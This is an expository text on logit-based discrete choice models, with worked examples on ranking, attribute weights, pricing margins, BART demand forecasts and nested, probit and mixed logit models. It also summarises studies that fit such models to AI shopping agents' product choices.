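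Rankings with ties need different treatment. In Dutch data that Stata's manual uses as an example, Inge de Wolf asked 22 human resource managers to choose and rank the six most suitable of 20 fictitious job applicants. One manager only sorted the six into the best three and three who were still acceptable. Allison and Christakis extended the method to such cases in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*. The usual approach is to add up the probabilities of all the orders the person might have had in mind. If a shopper puts A and B jointly ahead of C, the possible orders are A, B, C and B, A, C, and their probabilities add up to 49.2%.

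Unranked applicants are not tied in this sense. The manager did prefer some of them to others, but de Wolf did not ask which.

### Starting from the worst

Asking people for the worst product first, then the next worst, with exp(−V) as the weights, gives different ranking probabilities when there are three products. With two products the probabilities are the same, because rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. For A, B and C, the weights become 0.037, 0.041 and 0.067, and the probability that C comes last is 46.4%, compared with 49.2% when the ranking starts from the best. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 24.4% instead of 25.4%.

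In the best-first model, C is 1.65 times as likely as B to come last when they are the only two products, and 1.81 times as likely when A is also available. The difference is small here, but De Palma and Kilani prove that constant odds can hold for both best and worst choices only if all the products in any set are equally likely to be chosen.

The direction of ranking matters because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Ranking products from worst to best amounts to reversing the sign of every utility, and a reversed Gumbel distribution is no longer Gumbel. With normal errors, which are symmetric, the direction would not matter.

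Surveys that ask for both the best and the worst item raise the same problem. According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for these surveys multiplies the logit probability that an item is best by the logit probability, computed with the signs of the utilities reversed, that another is the worst of the rest. This agrees with Plackett-Luce for three items, because only a pair remains after the first choice, but it is a different model for four or more.

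### Do people's rankings fit the model?

S. D. Beggs, N. S. Cardell and Jerry Hausman introduced the rank-ordered logit to economics in 1981, in a study of the demand for electric cars. Hardly anyone had bought one, so they could not infer drivers' preferences from sales and instead used a survey that asked people to rank descriptions of hypothetical vehicles. According to *Willingness to Pay for Electric Vehicles and Their Attributes*, the study concentrated on households with several cars and with driving habits likely to suit an electric one. It still predicted a low market share, with limited range as the main concern, and found that tastes varied considerably between respondents.

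A model that gives everyone the same V handles varied tastes poorly. Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, point out that people's rankings often cluster around several typical orders, which popular ranking models are too rigid to reproduce. Suppose half of all buyers care mostly about quality and rank A, B, C, while the other half care mostly about price and rank C, B, A. Nobody ranks B first, but a Plackett-Luce model can predict that only by giving B a tiny weight, which would put it last almost every time. The best fit to these rankings gives B 1.41 times the weight of A or C, and so predicts that 41.4% of buyers will rank B first. If the model were fitted to first choices alone, it would instead give B a weight of zero.

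A useful test is therefore to compare estimates from first places with estimates from full rankings, which should agree apart from sampling error if the model is right. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, developed tests of this kind and applied them to rankings of eight mobile phone options. The estimated coefficients shrank towards zero as lower ranks were included. R. G. Chapman and Richard Staelin had already found in 1982 that estimates change with the number of ranks used, and many later studies found the same.

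Hausman and Ruud's explanation was that people rank their favourites more carefully than products they do not want. In the logit formula, this means the scale is smaller for lower places. If it is 1 for first place but 0.5 for second, a buyer who has already picked A puts B ahead of C 56.2% of the time instead of 62.2%. An analyst who assumes a single scale estimates a scale between the two, so the differences in V look smaller than they do in first choices. Hausman and Ruud proposed a version of the model that lets the scale differ between places.

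Yan and Yoo found that the same shrinkage can appear even when people rank every product with equal care. In their example population, three options have systematic utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the errors are uniformly distributed with the same variance as the Gumbel. Each person ranks the options by a single set of utilities, without mistakes. An analyst who wrongly assumes Gumbel errors obtains the following results from a very large sample.

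| | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| True systematic utility | 2.22 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Estimate from first places | 2.21 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Estimate from full rankings | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0 |
| True share of first places | 66.7% | 26.0% | 7.3% |
| Share predicted from full rankings | 64.9% | 24.8% | 10.3% |

Yan and Yoo's figures also show how this happens. In the whole population, 87.5% prefer the best option to the worst, but among people who rank the middle option first, only 80% do. If the best option has lost to the middle one, its error was probably low, so it is also more likely to lose to the worst. Gumbel errors are the special case in which this effect does not occur. With normal errors, the estimates shrink in much the same way.

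Shrinking coefficients are therefore evidence against the simple Plackett-Luce model, but not proof that people are careless about lower ranks. Nair, Bhat and colleagues also suggest that the model, rather than the mental effort of ranking, may explain the shrinkage. Yan and Yoo's population is artificial, so we cannot use it to decide which explanation is right for the mobile phone rankings. In their example, though, the estimates from first places reproduce every first-place share exactly, and adding the lower ranks makes the predictions worse. An analyst who wants to predict purchases has reason to check the lower ranks before including them.

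### Rankings by AI shopping assistants

Shops rarely learn how customers would rank the products they don't buy, but an AI shopping assistant will rank as many lists of products as an analyst submits. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, collected 32,400 such rankings and fitted Plackett-Luce models to them.

The study used real Amazon listings for 25 Lightning chargers, 22 robot vacuums and 25 pet leashes. For each category, it drew 600 random sets of ten products and presented each set in two random orders to reduce the influence of list position. Three models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) ranked the top five products in every list, once for each of three imaginary customers: one on a tight budget, one looking for value and one who wanted premium products. This produced 32,400 rankings.

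El Housni and Ibn Brahim estimated a separate utility V for every product in each category and for each of the nine combinations, rather than calculating V as a weighted sum of attributes. The log-likelihood is concave in these utilities, so a search for its maximum cannot get stuck on a lower peak. But a maximum may not exist. If a product comes first every time it appears, raising its utility always improves the fit, and the estimate grows without limit. They therefore subtracted a small penalty for large utilities from the log-likelihood.

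In 5,400 rankings of sets kept out of the estimation, the product with the highest estimated utility was the assistant's first choice 78.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. The rate was 88.9% for Gemini, 74.0% for Claude and 73.6% for ChatGPT. In two thirds of the rankings, the five products with the highest estimated utilities were the assistant's top five, in any order. On average (a geometric mean), the fitted models gave the observed top five, in the right order, a probability of about 1 in 27. If all orders were equally likely, it would be 1 in 30,240.

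Under Plackett-Luce the favourite sometimes loses, so the 21.2% of mismatches are not necessarily evidence against the model. In the example with A, B and C, even a correct model would match only 40.8% of first places. The high match rate shows that the assistants rank familiar products in a fairly stable order whichever others are present. It is weaker evidence for constant odds, because any model with the same order of utilities would give the same favourite. The test sets contained no new products, so the result does not show that the method could predict how an assistant would treat one.

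The second half of the study covers what these rankings could cost a retailer. The retailer decides which products to list, the assistant shows the customer only its top few, and the customer buys one of those or nothing. Suppose a shop lists A, B and C, and the assistant ranks them with the probabilities in the earlier table and shows the top two. It will hide C 49.2% of the time. If C earns the shop the most money, the shop may do better to drop B, so that every customer sees C.

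El Housni and Ibn Brahim compared a retailer who allows for this with one who assumes customers see everything. Ignoring the assistant reduced revenue by 2.52% to 11.37% on average, depending on how many products the retailer could list and how many the assistant showed. The largest loss in any one case was 57%. Losses were largest when the assistant showed only three products. In that setting, if the retailer could list up to ten products, the one who ignored the assistant listed an average of 8.35, when the best number averaged 4.20.

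A third retailer treated each assistant's ranking as fixed, in order of estimated utility, and lost at most 0.53% on average. Knowing which products an assistant prefers mattered far more for deciding what to list than knowing how often it departs from that preference.

The assistants' rankings and the 78.8% match come from real AI models, but all the revenue results come from synthetic customers. El Housni and Ibn Brahim built these customers' logit preferences by mixing the assistants' estimated utilities with random numbers. They also assumed that assistants follow the fitted Plackett-Luce models exactly. The cost of ignoring the assistant depended heavily on the proportions of the mixture. It was between 5.75% and 24.06% of revenue on average when customers' tastes were unrelated to the assistants' rankings, and between 0.59% and 5.74% when the tastes followed the rankings as closely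 as the design allowed. A retailer would have to find out how far its own customers agree with their assistants before using any of these figures.

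## Estimating attribute weights from choices

El Housni and Ibn Brahim estimated a separate V for every product, so their fitted models cannot predict sales of a product that has never been offered. An analyst who calculates V from attributes can. Suppose the shop adds product E, with a quality of 0.8 and a cheapness of 0.6. With weights of 3 and 2, its V is 3.6, and the logit formula gives it 35.5% of sales alongside A, B and C.

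In general, the analyst replaces V in the logit formula with a weighted sum:

V_i = w_1 × x_i1 + w_2 × x_i2 + …

where x_i1 is product i's level of the first attribute and w_1 is the weight on that attribute. Economists often call this version the conditional logit, as Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) do in their lecture notes.

### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose a free product has a cheapness of 1, and each dollar of price lowers that by 0.1. A then costs $7, B costs $3 and C costs $1. Since the weight on cheapness is 2, each dollar lowers V by 0.2.

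A weighted sum lets a gain on one attribute make up for a loss on another, however large the loss. If A lost all its quality, its V would fall by 2.7, and a price cut of $13.50 would restore it. Under the model, the shop could sell a worthless version of A as often as the real one by paying each customer $6.50 to take it. That prediction is not credible because it is so far from the data. Some shoppers reject anything below a minimum standard, whatever the price, and no set of weights describes that rule exactly.

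The sum also makes the value of one attribute independent of the others. An extra 0.1 of quality adds 0.3 to V whether the product is cheap or expensive. This is often wrong, since long battery life, for example, is worth more in a laptop that is light enough to carry. The analyst can allow for this by adding an interaction, an extra attribute equal to battery life multiplied by lightness, with its own weight.

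Attributes can also enter V in other forms. If V depends on the logarithm of price, a 10% rise has the same effect on V for a $5 product as for a $500 one. These changes don't make estimation harder, because V is still a sum of weights multiplied by known numbers.

### Finding the weights

The analyst sees what people bought and looks for the weights that make those purchases most probable. As with first places in a ranking, each purchase adds to the log-likelihood

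V of the product bought − ln(sum of exp(V) over the choice set).

Differentiating this with respect to the weight on quality gives

quality of the product bought − average quality that the model predicts,

where the average weights each product's quality by its choice probability. At the maximum, these differences add up to zero over all purchases. The fitted model therefore reproduces the average quality of what people bought, and the average level of every other attribute in V.

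In the example, purchases have an average quality of 0.655 and an average cheapness of 0.582. With both weights at zero, the model predicts equal shares, which give an average quality of 0.600 and an average cheapness of 0.633. Only weights of 3 and 2 match both observed averages.

Buyers here choose products that are less cheap than average, even though they like low prices, because the cheap products are also worse. An analyst who left quality out of V and estimated only a weight on cheapness would get −0.81 and conclude that buyers prefer to pay more. The same problem arises with real sales data whenever price rises with some quality the analyst has not measured. The analyst can reduce it by giving each product its own constant in V, which absorbs everything about the product that stays the same, and estimating the price weight from changes in price. That estimate can still be biased if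 sellers raise prices when demand is high. Setting prices at random avoids the problem.

A computer can find the best weights reliably because the log-likelihood is concave, like the one for the AI assistants' rankings. Its second derivative with respect to the weight on quality is minus the variance of quality, again calculated with the choice probabilities. If several weights change together, the second derivative is minus the variance of the corresponding combination of attributes. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. A derivation from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, credits McFadden with this result for any V that is linear in the weights.

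The curvature also determines how precise the estimates are. With 1,000 purchases from A, B and C, the standard error of each weight is about 0.7, which is large compared with weights of 3 and 2. If the analyst already knew the weight on cheapness, the standard error for quality would be only 0.14. The two weights are hard to estimate separately because higher-quality products almost always cost more. If price followed quality exactly, the log-likelihood would have a flat ridge instead of a single peak, and no number of purchases at those prices could separate the weights.

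### From weights to odds and money

Raising an attribute by one unit multiplies the product's odds against every other product by exp(weight). Quality runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 is more informative than a rise of one unit. With a quality weight of 3, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.3), or about 1.35.

The effect on the probability depends on the product's current share. An extra 0.1 of quality would raise A's share from 40.8% to 48.1%, but would raise a 2% share only to 2.7%.

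Dividing an attribute's weight by the size of the price weight gives buyers' willingness to pay, in dollars, for one more unit of that attribute. An extra 0.1 of quality adds 0.3 to V and each extra dollar of price subtracts 0.2, so buyers are willing to pay 0.3 / 0.2 = $1.50 for the improvement. A is 0.3 higher in quality than B, which is worth $4.50, and costs $4 more, so A is the better buy by 50 cents. Willingness to pay does not depend on the scale of the weights because it is a ratio of them.

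Willingness to pay for an attribute is estimated by dividing the attribute's weight by the price weight. If the estimated price weight is close to zero, a small error in it can double the estimated willingness to pay for every attribute.

### Buying nothing

Without an outside option, the model describes only how buyers divide their purchases among the products. If every price rises by $2, every V falls by 0.4 and the shares stay the same, as if buyers would pay any price provided that all the competitors charged it too.

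Suppose buying nothing has a V of 3. Then 23.2% of visitors buy nothing at the original prices, and 31.1% buy nothing if every price rises by $2.

To estimate the V of the outside option, the analyst needs to know how many people considered buying but did not. Purchase records alone do not include this, so analysts often have to assume a number of potential customers, such as the number of households in a town, and the estimate depends on that assumption.

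### How sales respond to price

Let s be a product's market share, p its price and b the size of the price weight, so that each dollar takes b off V. Write R for the sum of exp(V) over everything else in the choice set, including the outside option. Then

s = exp(V) / [exp(V) + R].

Differentiating with respect to V gives

exp(V) × R / [exp(V) + R]² = s(1 − s).

A dollar on the price lowers V by b, so the share falls at a rate of

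b × s(1 − s)

per dollar. For A, this is 0.2 × 0.408 × 0.592, or 4.8 percentage points. Of these, B gains 3.0 and C gains 1.8, in proportion to their existing shares. The response is greatest for a product with half the market. A product with a tiny share has few customers to lose, and one with nearly all the market has few who are close to leaving.

A is the better buy by 50 cents, so identical buyers who maximised V exactly would instead all keep buying A after a smaller rise in its price and all switch to B after a larger one.

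### Why sellers can charge more than cost

The price response determines how much a seller can charge. Suppose each unit costs c to supply. The seller's profit per potential customer is (p − c) × s. Raising the price by a small amount earns that amount more from each of the s buyers who stay, but loses the margin p − c on those who leave. At the most profitable price the two effects balance:

s = (p − c) × b × s(1 − s),

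so

p − c = 1 / [b(1 − s)].

If two identical sellers split the market and everyone buys from one of them, s is one half and each seller's margin is 2/b. If b is 0.2, the margin is $10.

Neither seller gains by changing its price. With a margin of $10 and half the market, each earns $5.00 per potential customer. Cutting its price by a dollar would raise a seller's share to 55.0%, and raising it by a dollar would lower the share to 45.0%, but either change would reduce its earnings to $4.95 per potential customer.

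If all buyers have the same tastes and always take the better offer, and the products are identical, the seller with the lower price gets every sale. When one seller's price is above cost, the other can take the whole market by charging a cent less. They keep undercutting each other until price equals cost and the margin is zero.

The scale connects these two results. If it rises from 1 to 10 while tastes stay the same, b rises from 0.2 to 2 and the margin falls from $10 to $1. At a scale of 100, the margin is 10 cents.

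Sellers can earn a margin even when buyers maximise utility. If the random part of utility in the logit model is taste, buyers are maximising, and they pay a margin because some prefer one seller and would stay after a small price rise. If the random part is error, sellers earn the same $10 margin from buyers who would do equally well with either seller. A regulator would probably view these two markets differently, but prices and sales are the same in both.

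Adding more sellers does not remove the margin either. With n identical sellers, the margin is n / [b(n − 1)], which falls from $10 with two sellers to $5.56 with ten, but never below $5. Each new seller brings an independent error for every buyer, so even with many sellers, each buyer still prefers one by an appreciable amount. An outside option limits margins more directly. If two sellers each have 40% of potential customers and the remaining 20% buy nothing, the margin is $8.33 rather than $10.

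In this model, a more accurate buyer always faces lower prices, but that need not hold when some mistakes are more profitable to sellers than others. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates a market in which two sellers choose a markup and a way of describing their fees, and a language model buys from one of them or from neither. The buyer chose the best offer 84.00% of the time with a calculator and 68.57% of the time when it saw verified total prices instead. But once Ning allowed for the sellers' incentives, the lowest possible gain to the consumer was 32.92 units with the calculator and 53.06 with the verified totals. The simulation is small, and when Ning resampled its scenarios, the difference ranged from favouring the calculator to favouring the totals. The result is still a useful warning against summarising a buyer's mistakes by their average frequency.

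### Forecasting rail travel in the San Francisco Bay Area

The best-known test of attribute weights is McFadden's forecast of demand for BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s. Commuters had never been able to take BART, so their past choices could show only how they valued attributes such as cost and travel time. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

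Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, estimated 22 weights from the choices 771 workers made before BART opened. The workers could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The fitted model's most likely option matched the worker's actual choice 67.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for predicting that everyone drove alone.

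Train divided the cost of each trip by the worker's wage, so a dollar matters less to someone who earns more. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives the value of time as a percentage of the wage. The weight was −0.0689 for a minute of walking and −0.0284 for a cost equal to one minute's pay, so workers would give up 2.43 minutes' pay to avoid a minute's walk. They valued a minute in a car at 227% of the wage and a minute on a bus at 91%. Train suggested that driving in heavy traffic is more tiring than sitting on a bus. These estimates are imprecise. Train's reported statistics imply a 95% interval for walking of roughly 90% to 400% of the wage.

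The value of time also depends on which costs the analyst counts. McFadden notes that people are more sensitive to a parking charge than to an equal dollar amount of wear on their car, so the weight of a dollar depends on the type of cost.

Train added three BART options to each worker's choice set, calculated V for those options from the old weights, and compared the predictions with the choices of workers sampled after BART opened.

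| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The predicted shares for the three BART options add up to 12.3%, and the actual shares add up to 6.8%. The prediction was nearly twice the actual figure and not far below the official forecast of 15%.

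The famous 6.3% comes from a second calculation, for which Train removed walking to BART from the choice sets and dropped the four people in the sample who walked. The two remaining BART options then had a predicted share of 6.3% and an actual share of 6.2%. McFadden's published figures for cars and buses also match this calculation. The close agreement was also partly luck, because only about 39 people in the sample reached BART by bus or car, which gives the actual share a standard error of about one percentage point.

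McFadden says the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport, and underestimated how much reaching BART by car or bus would matter.

Train looked for the cause of the errors. The assumption of constant odds can exaggerate the total share of a group of similar options, but it was not the main problem. Two models without it still overpredicted public transport by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the logit model.

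A better explanation was that walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback. Train had assumed that walking to BART and walking to a bus were equally attractive apart from their measured attributes. When he estimated the model again using choices made after BART opened, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. The weights people put on the walk, the wait and the ride did not differ significantly between bus and rail, so he could not attribute the lower constant to them.

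Some of the data were also wrong. Train's walking times to the bus came from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines, so they were too short. This error would make the model overpredict bus use, which it did. Train called his conclusions tentative and was preparing to repeat the tests with better data.

The old weights on time and cost worked fairly well for options that resembled existing ones, but they failed for walking to BART, because a new option's V also includes the value of everything not in the list of attributes. We can't estimate the value of a feature from past choices if no earlier option had it.

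### Coffee and loyalty

Barcode scanners, which spread in the late 1970s, made it possible to test such models on groceries by recording what each household bought. *A Logit Model of Brand Choice Calibrated on Scanner Data* (Guadagni and Little, 1983) fitted a multinomial logit to 32 weeks of ground coffee purchases by 100 households. V depended on the regular price, any temporary price cut, whether the store was promoting the product, and the household's loyalty to the brand and to the size of the pack. All of these were highly significant.

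Loyalty is a running average of the household's past purchases, in which recent ones count most. If each update gives the old average 80% of the weight and the latest purchase 20%, a household with a loyalty of 0.5 to a brand moves to 0.6 after buying it and to 0.4 after buying another.

According to Nuutinen (2012), in *A Consumer Choice Model in Retailing of Health Products*, Guadagni and Little showed that loyalty is the most important predictor of what a household will buy. Including loyalty improves the model's forecasts but makes the model harder to interpret, because loyalty is not an attribute of the coffee. A household that bought a brand last month may buy it again because it has always preferred that brand, or because the earlier purchase created a habit. The difference matters to a seller considering a discount. If purchases create habits, customers who try the brand because of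 the discount will keep buying some of it after the discount ends. If loyalty only reflects lasting tastes, they will return to their old brand.

The 1983 model applies to households that have already decided to buy coffee, so in the model a promotion can only take sales from other coffees. In *When and what to buy*, Guadagni and Little later added the decision whether to buy coffee at all. That decision depends on how much coffee the household has at home, on prices in the whole category, and on the advantage of buying now instead of later. This two-step model can be used to estimate a promotion's effect on total coffee sales as well as on each brand's share.

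New products are harder to handle if every product has its own constant. In 1996, Peter Fader and Bruce Hardie proposed building V from attributes such as brand and pack size, so that a new combination of familiar attributes has a V before anyone has bought it. Nuutinen used this approach for vitamins, hand sanitiser and other health products sold to healthcare workers. The model, estimated on purchases from 2008 and 2009, could predict shares for new products in 2010 and 2011. A new pack size of a familiar vitamin is a much easier case than BART, because people have already made choices involving each of its attributes.

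### What AI shopping agents respond to

In a shop, price, quality and shelf position usually change together, which makes it hard to estimate how much weight buyers give each one. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by setting them at random in a mock online store where AI agents shopped.

The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight Amazon listings of each. For each kind, they generated 500 versions of a results page with two rows of four products. They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The agent had to choose one product from the page that would suit a typical person.

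The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were released between April and June 2025 and have since been replaced by newer models. For each of the three, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit with a constant for every product, using between 3,756 and 3,953 choices.

Claude, GPT and Gemini all favoured the top row, with weights of 1.224, 1.045 and 0.344. Moving a product there from the bottom row multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 respectively. Their column preferences differed more. GPT strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. If Claude had a 4.5% chance of selecting a product in the bottom right corner, moving it to the second or third column of the top row made that chance about five times as high.

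Price entered V as a logarithm, with weights of −1.62, −1.61 and −2.19. For a product with a small share, these are roughly the percentage changes in sales when the price rises by 1%, and they are similar to published estimates for human shoppers. Dividing another attribute's weight by the size of the price weight gives the logarithm of the price ratio that would cancel that attribute's effect. For Claude and the top row, this is 1.224 / 1.623 = 0.754, and exp(0.754) is 2.13. A product could therefore cost 113% more in the top row than in the bottom row and be just as likely to sell. The other entries in the table were calculated the same way.

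| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bottom row to top row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The weights for position, at least, measure a bias in the agent and not a benefit to the customer, since nobody would knowingly pay twice as much for a product because of where it appears on a page. Economists would normally call these figures willingness to pay, but that term does not fit the position weights. An "Overall Pick" label might be evidence of quality in an ordinary shop, although here it was random.

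The "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. A label saying that few items remained had little effect on Claude or GPT but made Gemini less likely to choose the product. These results fit those of *Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents* (Sabbah and Acar, 2026), a later test of eight promotional tactics on four AI models. It found that only ratings consistently influenced the agents as they influence people, while scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects.

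The weights are specific to each model version. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top between its preview version and its official release. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and a position bias remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) has since measured the effect of position with a different design and a different set of seven models. When two offers had the same price, every model overwhelmingly chose the first one listed. The price advantage needed to offset this was at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, compared with 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. Position bias therefore appears again, but its value in money varies even more between models than Allouah and colleagues found.

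### Do buyers compute weighted sums?

Weights can predict choices well even if no buyer calculates anything like V. Someone who always takes the cheapest brand with at least four stars will buy more of a product when its price falls or its rating rises, so a logit model fitted to these purchases will have weights with the expected signs. Discussing commuters, McFadden similarly argues that forecasts that assume people maximise their own interests are often roughly right, because people learn rules that keep them close to those interests.

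Rule-based and weight-based models predict different choices when conditions change. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab varied prices, ratings and persuasive messages, and concluded that AI agents follow simple and brittle rules. An instruction about the user's preferences, such as a tight budget, worked almost like a strict limit. Human shoppers were much less sensitive to these changes. A logit model can approximate a strict limit with a very large price weight, but it would then badly mispredict how the agent chooses among products within the budget.

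Another test by Allouah and colleagues allows a direct check of the weighted sum. They showed the agents pages of listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. A buyer who gives ratings any positive weight and maximises V exactly would always choose that listing. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 71.3% of the time.

Under the weights estimated from the ordinary pages, an extra 0.1 stars multiplies a listing's odds by only 1.63 for Claude, so with eight listings in random positions, the higher-rated one should win about 18% of the time. Claude actually chose it much more often. Those weights came from pages where the products differed in many ways, and the randomness in the fitted model probably includes the difficulty of comparing them. Most of that difficulty disappears when only the rating differs.

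The position results in *A Cue's Hidden Price* show the same pattern. If the first of two offers wins 95% of the time at equal prices, and a 3.2% price difference is enough to cancel this advantage, the weight on the logarithm of price must be above 90. Allouah and colleagues estimated weights of around 2. The models and products differed, but a gap this large suggests that an agent's price weight depends on what else it has to compare. A shop that set prices on one kind of page using a weight estimated from another could have the weight wrong by a factor of more than 40.

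## Similar products and the limits of constant odds

When the shop added product E, A, B and C each lost 35.5% of their customers, as constant odds (IIA) require. But E, with a quality of 0.8 and a cheapness of 0.6, is much more like A or B than like C, so we would expect A and B to lose a larger share of their customers than C.

The problem is worst when the new product is an exact copy. Suppose the shop starts selling A under a second label at the same price. Both versions have a V of 3.3, so the logit formula gives each of them 29.0% of sales. Together they have 57.9%, up from 40.8% for A alone. B falls from 36.9% to 26.2% and C from 22.4% to 15.9%. With ten labels, A would have 87.3% of sales.

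An expected-utility maximiser who notices that the two versions of A are the same ignores the copy. Someone who preferred B to A has no reason to switch to A under another name, so B and C keep their buyers and only A's buyers split between the two labels. The plain logit model predicts this case less well than strict maximisation does, even if every buyer's choice is partly random.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. If a listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven recording 60% of the time and doesn't care who conducts, constant odds imply weights of 3, 2 and 2. The Debussy's share would then fall to 3/7, or 42.9%, when all three recordings are available, so the listener would usually choose Beethoven.

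In the best-known version, a traveller is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus. Constant odds give each option a third of the trips, so the car's share falls from 50% to 33.3%, even though the two buses differ only in colour. With enough extra buses, the car's share would fall to almost nothing, as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) illustrates with a train in place of the car.

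*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) reverses the example by starting with both buses in service. A logit model correctly gives the car a 50% share and each bus 25%. When the blue bus stops running, the model predicts that the car's share will rise to 66.7%, although the blue bus's passengers could board the red one instead. A model can therefore fit one choice set perfectly and still make wrong predictions when that set changes.

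Replacing the Gumbel errors with normal ones does not help if the errors remain independent. Three options with the same V and independent errors from the same distribution each win a third of the time, whatever that distribution is. McFadden makes a more general point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. Suppose people choose the pony over either bicycle half the time, and still choose it half the time when all three are available. The pony is then twice as popular as the red bicycle in the three-way choice, even though each is chosen half the time when paired with the blue bicycle. A model can produce this pattern only if its choice probabilities depend on which options are similar, as well as on each option's average utility.

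### Putting similar products in a nest

The nested logit model sorts products into groups, or nests, and lets the errors of products in the same nest be correlated. We can think of a purchase as a choice of nest followed by a choice within it. Pham and Mai (2026), in *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, give the formulas. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter λ, which is above 0 and at most 1. For each nest, let

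W = sum of exp(V/λ) over the products in the nest.

Then

P(nest) = W^λ / (sum of W^λ over all nests)

P(product i, given its nest) = exp(V_i/λ) / W.

If λ is 1 in every nest, the model is the ordinary logit. The correlation between the errors of two products in the same nest is 1 − λ², so the products are closer substitutes when λ is smaller.

Put A and its copy in one nest, and leave B and C in nests of their own. The first nest has W = 2 × exp(3.3/λ), so

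W^λ = 2^λ × exp(3.3) = 2^λ × 27.1.

The two versions of A count as 2^λ products instead of two. If λ is 0.1, that is only 1.07 products.

| λ | Correlation of the errors | Both versions of A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57.9% | 26.2% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 42.4% | 35.8% | 21.7% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 40.8% | 36.9% | 22.4% |

The nest also removes most of the false gain in average utility from a second label. If λ is 0.1, the log-sum rises from 4.20 to only 4.23, compared with a rise to 4.54 in the ordinary logit.

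Nests also matter for products that are similar but not identical. Suppose A and B are the same brand, and their nest has a λ of 0.5. If the shop stops selling B, 80% of B's customers switch to A and 20% to C. In the ordinary logit, 65% would switch to A. A brand owner deciding whether to drop B would want to know which figure is more accurate.

Constant odds still hold within each nest, and between products that are alone in their nests. The analyst has to choose the nests, which is easy for red and blue buses but harder for a laptop that resembles some competitors in price and others in weight.

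Estimation is also less reliable, because the log-likelihood can have several peaks when the analyst estimates the λ values along with the attribute weights. For fixed values of λ, it is concave in the weights. Pham and Mai developed a method that searches over the values of λ and calculates how far its current best fit could be from the true maximum. They applied it to 240 estimation problems from eight datasets. In the hardest case where the standard solvers all failed, the best result from three solvers with five restarts each was 4.31% worse than the new method's fit, even though the solvers had finished normally. The new method's running time can grow exponentially with the number of nests, but not with the number of customers.

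### Letting the errors be correlated directly

A probit model has normal errors, and the analyst can allow any correlations between them. The analyst doesn't have to divide the products into separate groups, so a laptop can be similar to one competitor in price and to another in weight.

Take the car and the two buses again, with equal V's and equally variable errors. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of the two buses, and suppose the car's error is independent of both. The car's share is

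1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π,

with the angle in radians. This is 33.3% if ρ is 0, 38.5% if it is 0.5, 44.9% if it is 0.9 and 50% if it is 1. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a noticeable error when the buses are in fact identical.

Ten products have 45 pairs of errors, so estimating every correlation separately soon becomes impractical. One can instead derive the correlations from differences in buyers' tastes, which make the errors correlated whenever V uses average weights. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, used this idea to study how commuters travelled to central Washington, D.C. Their predictions differed substantially from those of a logit model. They used three alternatives and considered a model with four or five quite feasible.

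### Letting tastes differ between buyers

The mixed logit model lets attribute weights vary between buyers but keeps independent Gumbel errors for whatever the weights do not explain, so each buyer's choice probabilities follow the logit formula. A product's market share is the average probability of choosing it over all buyers.

Suppose half of all travellers value any bus at +2 compared with the car, and the other half value it at −2. With one bus, the car's share is

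1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 11.9% in the first group, and

1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 88.1% in the second.

The average is 50%. With a second identical bus, these shares become

1 / (1 + 2 × exp(2)) = 6.3% and

1 / (1 + 2 × exp(−2)) = 78.7%,

which average 42.5%. A single logit model with the same initial shares would predict 33.3%.

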